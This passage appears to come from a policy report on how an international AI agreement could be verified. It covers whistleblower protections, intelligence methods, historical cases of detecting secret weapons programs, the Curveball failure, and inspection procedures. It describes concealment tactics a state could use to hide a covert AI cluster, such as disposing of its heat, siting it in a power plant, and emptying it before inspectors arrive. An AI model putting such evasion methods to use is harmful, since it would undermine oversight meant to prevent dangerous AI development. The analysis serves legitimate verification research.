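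The state can still find her without intercepting a word. Once the inspectors ask about the address, its security service can compare a list of people who knew about the shipments with a list of recent visitors. Suppose the data center has 1,000 employees, 30 of them knew about the shipments, and 200 visited the inspectors that month. If knowing about the shipments made no difference to who visited, about six people would be on both lists:

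$$30 \times \frac{200}{1{,}000} = 6$$

The security service could easily question all six. The inspectors could protect her better by waiting until all 1,000 employees had visited, so that all 30 remained suspects. At 200 visits a month, that would take five months, long enough for the medium project to train a large model.

Monitoring her phone would narrow the list further. The state might notice that she had looked up the treaty's asylum rules or started calling a relative abroad.

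Asylum only helps a whistleblower if she can leave the country. Article X forbids states to restrict her movement, but the state that is hiding the cluster controls the border. If it holds her passport, travel documents from another country may not get her across. The agreement could let her take refuge in the inspectors' building, but this would reveal that she had talked, and her family would still be outside.

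A potential whistleblower may decide to say nothing if she expects her brother to lose his job or the police to question her parents, so the state may never have to carry out a threat against her relatives. The draft treaty protects relatives too, but moving them all abroad before she reports would look suspicious.

Regular visits would make it harder for the state to punish her in secret afterward. If she missed the next one, the inspectors could ask to see her, and the state would have to explain her absence.

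### Money, anonymity, asylum and espionage

Article X mentions incentives but doesn't promise money. The draft treaty explains that rewards could encourage people to report but might look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Clark and Sohn's old proposal for a legal duty to report partly avoids this objection, because someone who reports a violation is obeying the law. But the state that wrote the law may itself be breaking the agreement, and it would then be unlikely to prosecute people for not reporting the violation.

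Supporters of rewards can point to healthcare, where employees expose a much larger share of frauds than in industries that rarely offer rewards. They can also answer the charge of bribery by proposing a fund that every party pays into and that rewards reports about any of them, so that no state would be paying off another's citizens. States could combine a duty to report, which would give whistleblowers a legal defense, with a reward, which would help them start a new life.

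Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only after someone has independently confirmed the allegation, which would discourage false claims. But an engineer who has to flee needs money immediately, and confirmation may take months. The authority could pay for her move and living costs at once and hold back the rest of the reward until the allegation is confirmed.

States would also have to decide whether to accept anonymous reports, which Rotblat wanted to ignore. Such reports are harder to follow up, but insiders may reasonably worry that their names will leak from an authority in which every party has representatives.

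Investigators can still follow up with someone who reports anonymously. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the employee who used it monthly updates. Inspectors can also question an employee in person and protect their identity if they keep the name out of their files. Completely anonymous tips should still count when inspectors can easily check them without knowing who sent them, as with the address of a hidden data center.

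A promise of asylum may lead some people to invent violations so that they can move to a richer country. False reports could waste inspections, which the draft limits to 20 a year in any one country. States could refuse asylum until inspectors confirmed the report, but this would leave an honest engineer unprotected if the engineer's government emptied the site before the inspectors arrived.

States should decide asylum separately from the reward. The reward should depend on whether the report was correct, and asylum on whether the person is in danger, which is closer to the Refugee Convention's existing test. Someone could accuse a government just to put themselves in danger and qualify for asylum. States could limit this abuse by giving temporary protection first, and a permanent right to stay only to people whose accounts remained credible under questioning. Some fabricators would still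 get in, but that would probably do less harm than deterring honest insiders.

Governments may worry most that the reporting channel will help foreign spies. Article X protects people who give information to any party, so an American who told the Chinese government about a hidden US cluster could qualify for protection. Baker and colleagues propose limiting what employees can reveal. The two sides would agree in advance on the kinds of violation employees could describe and the questions verifiers could ask. Employees could not hand over models, data or code digitally. They could tell their own government if a verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

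An official could object that nobody can enforce these limits on someone who wants to break them, because the conversation is private by design. An employee can explain the idea behind a new training method in a few minutes, even though they couldn't recite the billions of numbers that make up a model.

The draft treaty's response to this fear could make the reporting channel useless. Article IX lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, and few people would report their government with one of its officials in the room. A better concession would be to protect only reports made to the verification authority. If the authority failed to act by a deadline, insiders could report to another party with the same protection. A government that still found this too dangerous could refuse to sign, and other states would need their intelligence agencies to reach its insiders.

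## What intelligence agencies can see, and their record

Intelligence agencies can photograph a site, trace its suppliers, break into its computers or recruit someone who works there, without waiting for an insider to come forward. Arms control treaties have relied on some of these methods since 1963, mostly to detect explosions and count large objects such as missile launchers. Under an AI agreement, agencies would need to find much smaller sites and work out what people are doing inside them.

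### What treaties allow

The United States and the Soviet Union first relied on national technical means because they could not agree on inspections. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, describe how the two sides discussed banning all nuclear tests but disagreed about the number of on-site inspections. The treaty that took effect in 1963 left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from a distance. Each side used its own equipment, such as radiation sensors, to check for the tests that were banned.

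Two agreements from 1972 also relied entirely on national technical means. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement known as SALT I stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. In the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. A state could not blind a satellite with a laser, for example, or build a roof over its missile silos to hide them.

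The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START I treaty kept these methods and added on-site inspections. Satellites can count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile. START I also required each side to share nearly all the measurements its missiles radioed back during test flights. Attested logs would play a similar role in an AI agreement, but research on an unlogged machine is much easier to hide than a missile test.

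Article X of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* repeats the ABM Treaty's promises almost word for word. It also encourages but doesn't require members to look for dangerous AI activities in countries that haven't joined. The verification authority would have no intelligence service of its own, because creating one strong enough to reassure every member would be unprecedented. The United States and China would each use their existing agencies to run a separate verification effort.

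The permission in arms control treaties to use national technical means usually doesn't cover recruiting spies, which isn't a technical means, or breaking into foreign computers. These are two of the most revealing ways to collect intelligence, and states use both anyway, but a government that catches a spy can imprison the spy without violating the treaty. The draft includes cyber operations in its definition of national technical means, but not human spying.

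This addition conflicts with the promise not to interfere. If an American company found Chinese hackers in its network and locked them out, it would be blocking a verification method that the draft, read literally, protects. The draft requires countries to follow international law when using national technical means, but governments disagree about how it applies to hacking. Negotiators could avoid the problem by leaving cyber operations out and accepting that each side will try them anyway.

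The ban on deliberate concealment could be more useful. Data centers normally have roofs, so negotiators would have to define what counts as concealment. The ABM Treaty exempted existing construction practices, but the draft has no such exemption. If the ban clearly covered measures like pumping a building's heat into a lake or falsifying its electricity records, other states could object to the concealment without first proving what research the building was for.

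### How visible each project is

The draft treaty rates how useful different methods would be for finding hidden chips in another country. The table gives some of these ratings for three cluster sizes, measured in H100 equivalents.

| Method | 100 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Not rated useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Power monitoring | Not rated useful | Very useful | Very useful |
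| Supply chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black market monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Not rated useful |
| Human intelligence and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

The first two sizes match the small and medium projects, and the large project is ten times the biggest size in the table. The ratings are judgments, and they leave out intercepted communications and break-ins. The satellite rating for 10,000 chips seems optimistic, at least if the state has put the chips in an existing factory.

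The ratings cover finding chips, which is easier than finding research. Under the draft, any cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside a monitored facility is a violation, so an agency that finds one doesn't need to prove what it is for. But the agency does need to establish that the building contains chips, and satellites can rarely do that.

### Satellites, heat and power lines

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so the medium project would give off about 14 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because this heat is hard to mask. A state could still put the computers underground or release the heat into a large body of water. It could also put them where the heat would not be surprising, such as at a paper mill, a glassworks or a legal data center, which may give off just as much.

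Government satellites can probably see more than the commercial ones that public analysts use, and an agency can point them at the same site repeatedly. The images may reveal deliveries of computing equipment or new cooling units, but they don't show what research is done inside.

Even a very accurate search would produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings that use about as much power as the medium project, and one of them contains it. If analysts rule out 99 percent of the other buildings, they would still have about 100 to investigate. Inspecting them all would take five years under the draft's annual limit of 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites). The number of buildings and the accuracy rate are invented, but analysts would need other evidence to narrow the list.

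Power lines mainly reveal very large sites. The draft notes that even public satellite images show the lines supplying aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which can use as much electricity as a large data center. A state could bury a new line, but the digging would be slow and visible to satellites. Putting the computers somewhere that already has a large power supply would be easier. The draft therefore suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it. China has dozens of smelters, so these visits would have to be separate from the 20 challenge inspections.

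Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating how much computing a site does from electricity grid data, obtained through espionage if necessary. They expect this to work mostly for large violations. To avoid this, a state could put a data center inside a power plant, where it would use electricity before it reached the grid. The medium project would need 1.4 percent of the output of a one-gigawatt plant, which is less than many coal plants use to run their own pumps and fans.

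None of these methods would detect the small project. The large one would be very hard to hide, but a state could declare the site and lie about the work done there, and auditors and insiders would then have to discover the truth.

### Chips and money

Sales records may reveal smaller projects than satellites can, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Investigators can compare a manufacturer's sales with the number of chips at declared sites to find any that are unaccounted for. According to the draft treaty, even classified government programs are likely to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Customs records can also show whether a region imports far more chips than its declared data centers need.

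Some AI chips are already hard to trace. According to the draft, smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for 10 to 100 medium projects. Many of the buyers may have been ordinary companies that wanted to get around US export controls, so a smuggled chip is weak evidence of covert research. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could avoid customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones.

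Payments are another clue. The small project's $3 million chip purchase would look like one by a university or startup, and the medium project's $300 million purchase would look like one by a cloud computing company. The large project's $30 billion would be much harder to explain, though a state could spread it over several years and many shell companies.

Wasil and colleagues propose requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report in the United States led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. But a state can order its own banks not to tell foreigners about its covert project. Foreign agencies would then see only payments that crossed a border.

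Neither kind of record shows what happens to the chips afterward, so a dealer who loses track of 10,000 chips leaves the same gap in the records as one who sells them to a secret laboratory.

### Intercepted messages and break-ins

Intercepted messages can reveal a project's purpose. Even when an agency can't read them, it may notice that several AI researchers have started switching off their phones near the same address every morning. The medium and large projects have hundreds or thousands of people who could make such a mistake, and must also communicate with suppliers. The small project has only 20 people, who could do almost everything in one room.

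Many innocent organizations would look like a hidden AI project from outside. Companies protecting trade secrets and military laboratories doing permitted research also use encryption and ban phones. Strong encryption is free, so agencies may learn who is talking to whom but not what they are saying.

A state could also use AI to hide real conversations among fake ones. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, imagines a state that generates ten fake phone calls for every call of intelligence value. Listening to the calls might then do more harm than good, but Mulligan suggests that a human source could tell the agency which ones were genuine.

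An agency that broke into a project's network could read its code and results and compare them with what the state had declared. A project's size matters less here, so even a small one is vulnerable if its computers are online. But the agency first has to know whose network to enter, and the project can disconnect its computers from the internet. This would be fairly easy for 20 people in one building and harder for a large project spread over many sites.

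The files might not show whether the research was forbidden, because permitted and forbidden experiments can share much of their code. The accused state could also claim that the intruders planted the files. An intruder trying to check compliance looks much like one trying to steal a model or sabotage the data center, so a state that discovers the break-in may reasonably treat it as an attack.

### Recruited agents

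A recruited agent can explain what the computers are for, including those with no outside connection. Unlike most whistleblowers, an agent may be talking because a foreign officer spent months persuading them. The agency needs only one agent, but the small project has far fewer people to recruit, and the state can vet all 20 of them carefully.

Intelligence officers traditionally recruit people through money, ideology, compromise and ego. Mulligan thinks AI researchers may have less common motives, because many have mixed feelings about their work. Someone who fears that AI could end humanity may not care much which country wins the AI race. Under an agreement, an officer could tell such a person that their government is breaking a promise meant to prevent a catastrophe, which might persuade them more than asking them to help a rival country.

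The officer also has to recognize a useful clue. Mulligan worries that officers without AI training would miss the importance of a technical remark and never report it, so he wants all officers to learn the basics. This matters especially for covert AI projects, because the first clue may come from someone with an ordinary job, such as a technician who complains about a strange delivery.

Recruiting agents in a closed society is getting harder. Security services can use AI to search years of camera footage for signs that an intelligence officer and an agent visited the same place at different times. Small drones may soon be able to follow every suspected officer around the clock. Mulligan expects officers to adapt with more careful methods and better cover identities. He may be right, but the agent still takes most of the risk, since a captured officer might only be expelled.

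False informants are also a bigger problem than before. Someone with a plausible job at a ministry can use a language model to invent secrets and an image generator to fake the evidence. An AI agreement would increase demand for such claims, because every member would want reports of hidden data centers.

Mulligan cites an AI system that could tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even 98 percent might not be enough, because if only one in every 100 people offering information about a hidden data center were honest, the system would let through about two liars for each honest person.

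### How long past programs stayed hidden

Secret weapons programs give a rough idea of how long detection takes and where it comes from. The dates below are commonly cited but approximate, partly because governments rarely disclose exactly when their agencies first learned something.

| Program | Start | First known detection | Main source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1941, through British research that fed into it | Soviet agents | None |
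| Biopreparat (Soviet biological weapons) | 1973 | 1989 | A laboratory director who defected to Britain | 16 years |
| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | A defector and postwar inspectors | 9 years |
| Libya's revived nuclear program | 1995 | About 2000 | Intelligence on its foreign suppliers | 5 years |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile group, though agencies may have known earlier | 2 years |
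| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | 2006 to 2007 | Satellite images, then photographs from inside | 5 to 6 years |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 at the latest | US, British and French intelligence | Up to 3 years |

People with inside knowledge were the main source in at least three of the seven cases, and they also mattered at Al Kibar. The Syrian reactor looked like a plain square building from above, but photographs from inside showed that it was a reactor. A data center in a converted factory would be similarly hard to identify from above, and even photographs of its AI chips would not show what research they were used for.

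Human sources were not always quick. The longest delay in the table, for the Soviet biological weapons program, ended only when someone defected. Western governments had suspected the program existed since at least 1979, when anthrax killed people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, but until the defection they did not know how large Biopreparat was.

The Soviet Union was much faster to detect the Manhattan Project because it already had agents in the right places. Klaus Fuchs was giving the Soviets British nuclear research before he went to work on the American bomb. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached them himself in 1944. Soviet scientists received the design of the plutonium bomb from two spies, which made them more confident that it wasn't American disinformation. An agency investigating a covert AI project would have the same reason to want a second source.

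The Manhattan Project was vulnerable to spies partly because it needed rare experts and could not be very selective about whom it hired. A covert AI project that depends on leading researchers would have a similar problem. But many of the Soviet spies were communists, and it isn't clear that fear of AI would inspire as many people to take such risks.

The table cannot show how likely agencies are to find a secret program, because it leaves out every program that nobody has found. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the table suggests. Well-known cases may also be unusual in other ways. Iraq, for example, was under close scrutiny after 1991, and in 2002 Western agencies made the opposite mistake by concluding that it had restarted its weapons programs.

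Still, the delays are worrying for an AI agreement. The median delay is about five years, while the medium project could train a large model in about four months. Agencies might do better if they were already watching AI researchers and chip suppliers when the agreement began. But they would be looking for sites smaller than most of the weapons plants in the table.

### What US agencies could do now

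IFP wants US agencies to prepare before there is any agreement to verify. In August 2026, it recommended that the NSA, the CIA and the FBI collect more information on Chinese AI regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, computer systems and chip companies. Their specialists on Chinese technology would work in one place and share the same intercepted messages and reports from human sources. The agencies would also hire AI experts from the private sector to help interpret the material. This is meant to help them warn senior officials when Chinese AI development becomes dangerous or when someone is breaking commitments to manage its risks.

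IFP also recommends that agencies develop their own ways to find large concentrations of foreign computing power and learn what that computing power is for. They would combine satellites, infrared sensors, human sources, intercepted communications and records of chip sales, much as US agencies track nuclear material to support the International Atomic Energy Agency. IFP argues that governments may want to make a deal before technical verification is ready, in which case intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

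Tracking chips early would help agencies detect projects that a state begins before signing. An agency that already knows where most chips are can notice when some disappear, while one that starts later may never learn that the missing chips existed. The draft treaty also recommends that states establish this baseline in advance. These are proposals, and the public can't know how much of this US agencies already do in secret.

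The same recommendation in IFP's plan would also help US AI companies keep out foreign spies by dividing up information, watching for physical intrusions and feeding intruders false information. These measures would protect models from theft, but they would also make it harder for China to check whether the United States was complying. China might then hesitate to sign, or hide more of its own work in return. If both countries rely on spying to verify compliance, each has to leave the other some way to check.

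In a March 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Mulligan argues that agencies will need human sources more as AI improves. His first reason is that AI will make satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap enough for everyone. He compares this to betting on horse races, where human judgment can again provide the small advantage that wins money once all serious gamblers use the same data and models.

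This comparison makes sense for countries that are trying to get ahead of each other, but verification doesn't require either side to have an advantage. If both the United States and China could analyze satellite images cheaply, each could check the other better. Human sources would still matter for detecting a covert AI project, because they can learn things that satellites can't see.

His second reason is that AI will flood electronic communications with fakes, which human sources can help identify. The third is that AI may make electronic messages less secure, while old methods such as leaving a memory card in a discarded paper cup will still work. Both reasons are plausible, but the article includes no measurements of how well human sources perform. AI surveillance could also leave agencies with fewer sources, even if it makes each one more valuable.

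Mulligan also accepts that human intelligence loses value overall as fewer people have access to secrets. This is a serious problem for detecting automated research, because a foreign agency targeting a small, fully automated project would have to identify and recruit one of about six people, or someone close to one of them.

### Countries that depend on other countries' spies

Most countries could not do this kind of search themselves. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would receive everything the verification authority learned. Other members would be guaranteed sensitive information only if the two powers invited them into their discussions. A smaller country might therefore have to take the two powers' word that nobody was cheating.

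Either of the two powers might stay silent about a discovery to protect an agent or a break-in that was still producing information. If each had a covert project and knew about the other's, neither might want to start a dispute that could expose both projects. Baker and colleagues list as one of the main disadvantages of relying on national intelligence that third parties have difficulty checking it.

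Sharing intelligence with allies only partly solves this. Agencies commonly require the recipient to get permission before passing information on, so a small country might learn about a hidden data center but not be allowed to warn its neighbors.

Smaller countries have some ways to check for themselves. Anyone can now order commercial satellite images that show details about 30 centimeters across, and AI is making them cheaper to analyze. Several governments could fund a shared team of analysts. Countries that chips pass through on their way to other buyers also have customs records that larger agencies may need, and could trade these records for information.

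These methods would mostly help with large sites. For smaller ones, countries without strong intelligence services would depend on an authority that can inspect a site after a tip from someone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked this way, and members without spies in the country under investigation have still benefited. It used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and it demanded a special inspection in North Korea after it received intelligence about undeclared plutonium.

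## From a tip to a finding that other states accept

Suppose the engineer has told the inspectors the address where her managers were sending pumps. Before other states will act, the verification authority has to decide that her report deserves attention, find other evidence, get inspectors into the building and convince governments of what the inspectors saw there.

The version of Article X on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* specifies who would make most of these decisions. The table follows her report through each decision. The delays reflect a judgment about what an accused state could most easily do.

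| Step | Who decides | How the accused state can cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | The authority's Information Consolidation division | Flood the channel with hoaxes in advance |
| Screening | Probably the same division | Offer innocent explanations that take time to check |
| Corroboration | The division, using what member states choose to share | Hide records and frighten other witnesses |
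| Approving an inspection | A majority of the Executive Council | Lobby members and ask for more evidence first |
| Inspection | A team that both the accused and the requesting state approve | Reject inspectors or argue about access |
| Finding | Probably the Executive Council | Dispute what the evidence means |

### How much one tip proves

If most states comply, even a fairly reliable tip can be wrong more often than right. Suppose the authority sees a 5 percent chance that a particular state is hiding a cluster. A tip like the engineer's arrives in 30 percent of cases where a state is cheating and in 2 percent of cases where it is honest, since a delivery of pumps can have an innocent explanation. These are made-up numbers. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the state is cheating once the tip has arrived:

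$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.44$$

In 1,000 such cases, 50 states would be cheating, and 15 of them would prompt a tip, but so would 19 of the 950 honest states. An authority that sent inspectors after every tip would therefore visit more honest states than cheating ones, and each fruitless visit would make the next one harder to approve.

A second, independent tip of the same strength raises the probability of cheating to about 92 percent. Each tip is 15 times as likely to arrive when a state cheats as when it does not, so each one multiplies the odds of cheating by 15.

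However, some governments would start above or below 5 percent. A rival that already saw a 30 percent chance of cheating would be 87 percent sure after one tip, while an ally that started at 1 percent would be only 13 percent sure. After two tips, the rival would be at 99 percent and the ally at 69 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so the authority may need much more evidence to convince an accused state's allies than to convince its rivals.

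The 92 percent also depends on the two sources being independent. If the second source is only repeating the first, its report adds nothing, and the authority will often be unsure whether this has happened. The table assumes that a second source whose information has the same origin as the first's always repeats the story, whether or not it is true.

| Chance that the two sources share an origin | Probability of cheating after both reports |
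|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 44% |

Even a small chance that two reports share an origin removes much of the second report's value. Reports from different people can share an origin too. An informant who lives near a converted factory might suspect that it hides a data center because of the new cooling units on its roof. A satellite analyst who sees the same units would seem to confirm the suspicion, but together they have established only that the factory has new cooling units.

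Rotblat feared a flood of hoaxes, which he thought could even cause international crises. Such a flood would also make honest tips weaker evidence. Suppose the authority receives hoaxes on 20 percent of all states, whether or not they cheat. It would then receive at least one report on 44 percent of cheating states and 22 percent of honest ones. If it can't tell hoaxes from real tips, a report raises the probability that a state is cheating from 5 percent to only about 10 percent.

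Ignoring anonymous reports, as Rotblat suggested, wouldn't stop people who were willing to lie under their own names. Ranking reports by how easily inspectors can check them would probably work better. An analyst can look up the engineer's address in an hour, and someone inventing thousands of hoaxes would have trouble finding an address with suspicious cooling equipment for each one.

### Curveball

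Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and Britain relied on an informant codenamed Curveball. He was an Iraqi asylum seeker who began telling a foreign intelligence service in early 2000 that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile facilities. That service would not let American officers question him, but it shared his information, which became about 100 US reports. The Pentagon's human intelligence service saw its job as passing the information on and did not try to check whether he was honest. It left that to analysts, who could judge little more than whether his story was technically plausible.

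In October 2002, the main US intelligence assessment stated that Iraq had mobile facilities and attributed this to multiple sources. Nearly all the information came from Curveball, and three other people had supplied one report each. US intelligence had already warned that one of the three was a fabricator, but the assessment still included his report. Another retracted his story a year later.

Evidence also contradicted Curveball's account. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the trailers used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They also took failed searches for the facilities as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. An accused state can't clear itself if investigators count both finding something and finding nothing as evidence of guilt.

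After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that the mobile facilities had existed. In May 2004, more than four years after Curveball's first report, the CIA formally declared his reports fabricated.

The Butler review, a British inquiry that reported in 2004, described a different failure. British intelligence had received the same man's story through the foreign service and could not question him until after the war. The reports it received left out that the facilities would have made a wet slurry, which doesn't keep as long as a dried agent. With that detail, the story would not have supported the British claim that Iraq had recently produced stocks. The review called the reports seriously flawed but did not conclude that he had invented everything. In September 2002, a second informant had seemed to back him up by describing mobile fermentation equipment, but had not connected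 it with weapons.

The American and British assessments both depended heavily on one man whom neither government had properly questioned, though they looked like two separate opinions. The same could happen under an AI agreement if two governments reported a hidden cluster to the authority and both had heard about it from the same defector.

### Evidence that agencies won't show

The authority could ask both governments where their information came from, but they might refuse because the answer could expose their sources or methods. A photograph can reveal how much detail a satellite can capture, and a remark made in a meeting of five people can identify the one who repeated it. An agency that shares an intercepted message may never be able to read another from the same target, because the target will change its codes.

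Agencies sometimes keep such evidence even from experts in their own government. Before the Iraq war, British intelligence withheld a report on chemical weapons from the Defence Ministry's specialists to protect its source. Senior officials believed the report justified confident public claims. The specialists, who had not seen it, thought the claims were too strong, and the Butler review agreed with them.

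The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats secret evidence as one kind of information among several. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what a state reports about itself, what the agency's inspectors collect, and everything else, which includes public sources and information that states volunteer about each other. Analysts compare all three and draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Inspectors can therefore use a foreign government's claim to decide where to look, and the agency can base its conclusion on what they find there.

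This works only if inspectors are allowed in. North Korea refused the special inspection that the IAEA demanded in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An authority with its own spies would need less help from governments, but Baker and colleagues point out that this would expose every member to new intelligence risks.

Under an AI agreement, a government that wanted to protect a source could hand over only an address and the reasons for suspicion that a neutral analyst could check, such as the site's cooling equipment. The authority could also ask each government whether any of the information came from another country's intelligence service. A government might lie, but it could answer without naming anyone.

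Public information would help the many states that have no spies of their own. The IAEA's Open Source Information System gathers news reports, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and analysts check the results. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build a similar database for AI, since they wouldn't need any government's consent. The database probably wouldn't reveal a small hidden cluster, but it could give neutral governments evidence of a larger one without requiring them to trust an American or Chinese agency.

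### Getting into the building

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a challenge inspection. According to Scher, it lets inspectors visit any facility in any member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested such an inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, or governments may have feared making a mistaken accusation. Nobody knows how a powerful state would behave if inspectors arrived to investigate an accusation.

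Article X gives the accused state more ways to delay. When the Executive Council considers a report, it can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. The article sets no deadline for choosing, so a member friendly to that state can keep asking for more information. In the version that requires consensus, the United States or China could block the inspection.

Once the authority calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. But the United States and China would both sit on the Council, so if either were the target, it would probably hear about the request before the 24 hours began. It could then start emptying the building before anyone had the right to search its trucks. The state that wants the inspection can reduce this risk by pointing its own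 satellites at the site before it makes the request.

The accused state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. This makes the result easier for other governments to accept, because the accused state can't easily claim that inspectors it approved are biased. But the accused state could also reject one name after another. The draft asks the authority to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to approve enough people in advance and could not withdraw their approval after an accusation.

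Negotiators could remove more of the delay by letting every inspection go ahead unless a large majority of the Council voted within a day to stop it. Scher suggests having an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve search warrants. A judge would be harder to lobby than a council of governments, but a state that expected to cheat might never consent to an independent judge.

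### What remains after the chips have gone

The small project's 100 chips would fill about 13 eight-chip servers, which could leave on one truck. The medium project would have about 1,250 servers. Moving them within a day would take many people and vehicles, so satellites might detect the move.

Even if a hall is empty, inspectors could measure its power supply and cooling capacity, compare them with what the owner claims to do there, and look for server racks and network cables. In the engineer's case, they could count the pumps. This could show that the building had once held a large cluster, but not what research it was used for. Computer chips leave behind nothing comparable to the radioactive material that nuclear work can leave.

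The state would also need somewhere to put the chips. Krawec suggests that companies could give the authority a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data center, similar to the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. If the state moved its hidden chips to a declared site, inspectors would count more hardware there than the inventory listed. Krawec considers this hard to introduce at present, because no authority has the power to demand such inventories. The check would also fail if the state moved the chips to a second hidden building.

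Deleting the data would remove the best evidence of what the project was for. Even so, Scher expects research to leave a paper trail, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results. Copies may survive on laptops, in notebooks or on forgotten backups. The operator of a declared data center, unlike that of an undeclared cluster, has already handed over fingerprints of its records, so it would have to explain why it could no longer produce the originals.

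Old purchase records can expose a program long after the main evidence is gone. Iraq appears to have secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991. In early 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 the country had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could have used. A senior official defected that August, and Iraq then admitted that it had made large quantities of biological agents. The inspectors succeeded, but only years after the violation, and an AI project could have finished its work in that time.

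The authority should therefore not treat an empty building as proof of innocence. Suppose inspectors find proof at 60 percent of sites where a violation took place, and never at an innocent site. If two independent tips had raised the probability of cheating to 92 percent, a fruitless inspection would lower it only to 83 percent. After a single tip, it would fall from 44 to 24 percent. But investigators also have to lower their estimate when inspections repeatedly find nothing. In early 2003, UN inspectors in Iraq were finding little at the sites they visited, and the Butler review expressed surprise that British officials did not reconsider their intelligence.

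### Interviews and lie detectors

Before an inspection, it is easier to remove files from a building than to remove the staff. Scher says the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's staff, and he proposes similar interviews with AI researchers and officials. Inspectors could ask several people separately about ordinary details, such as who replaced broken servers or when the night shift started. Staff who had rehearsed a cover story might not have agreed on answers to these questions.

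Inspectors also have to be prepared to believe a denial. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators questioned most of the people linked to Curveball's story or the sites he had described. Some denied that the mobile weapons program had ever existed, and they appear to have been telling the truth.

A reliable lie detector would make such denials much more useful, but the polygraph isn't one. It records bodily responses, such as breathing and sweating, while a person answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests. Scher notes, however, that scientists have not established that the polygraph screens people reliably, citing a 2003 report by the US National Research Council.

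Screening is difficult because guilty people are rare. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 AI researchers, including the 14 who work on the small project. A test that catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people would flag about 11 of the 14 and 99 innocent researchers, so nine out of ten people who fail would be innocent. The test would be more useful on 20 people who worked in a suspicious building, since a larger share of them would probably have something to hide.

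Scher wants governments to sponsor research into better lie detection and to use it on high-risk researchers and on officials who might know about covert projects. He argues that investigators could use even an unreliable result to decide where to look next. But Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology, and that concern seems right for an agreement that depends on whistleblowers. A state with a good lie detector could ask everyone on a covert project each month whether they had talked to an inspector, and could probably keep using it at home whatever the treaty's terms.

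### Deciding without a confession

Inspectors may find evidence that is suggestive but not conclusive. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses for this situation. The authority can first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts. It can then investigate the suspected organization more closely and, if necessary, demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off its declared AI data centers during the investigation, though this would be expensive and wouldn't stop a hidden cluster. States could also impose a partial penalty, so that a violator couldn't gain much from a series of ambiguous violations.

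These options let the authority match its response to the strength of the evidence. A 44 percent chance of cheating is enough to ask the state about the engineer's address, and probably enough to inspect it, but it is far too low for sanctions.

Governments will find it easier to agree on what is in a building than on what it is for. Before the 2003 war, nobody doubted that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of aluminum tubes. Some analysts thought they were for enriching uranium, but the evidence later pointed to rockets. The draft treaty's ban on unmonitored clusters would avoid some of these disputes, because inspectors would only have to find the chips.

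Obstructing an inspection should also be a violation. Baker and colleagues note that states can define a refusal to cooperate as a breach, and can presume that a state which refuses is hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Neutral governments can all see that a state kept inspectors out for a week, even if they never agree on what a deleted training run was for.

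## Whether AI systems doing the research would report it

If AI systems replaced all the researchers on the small covert project, only about six people would know about it. But the AI agents doing the research would have access to the evidence. If one of them reported the project to the verification authority, that could partly make up for the loss of human witnesses.

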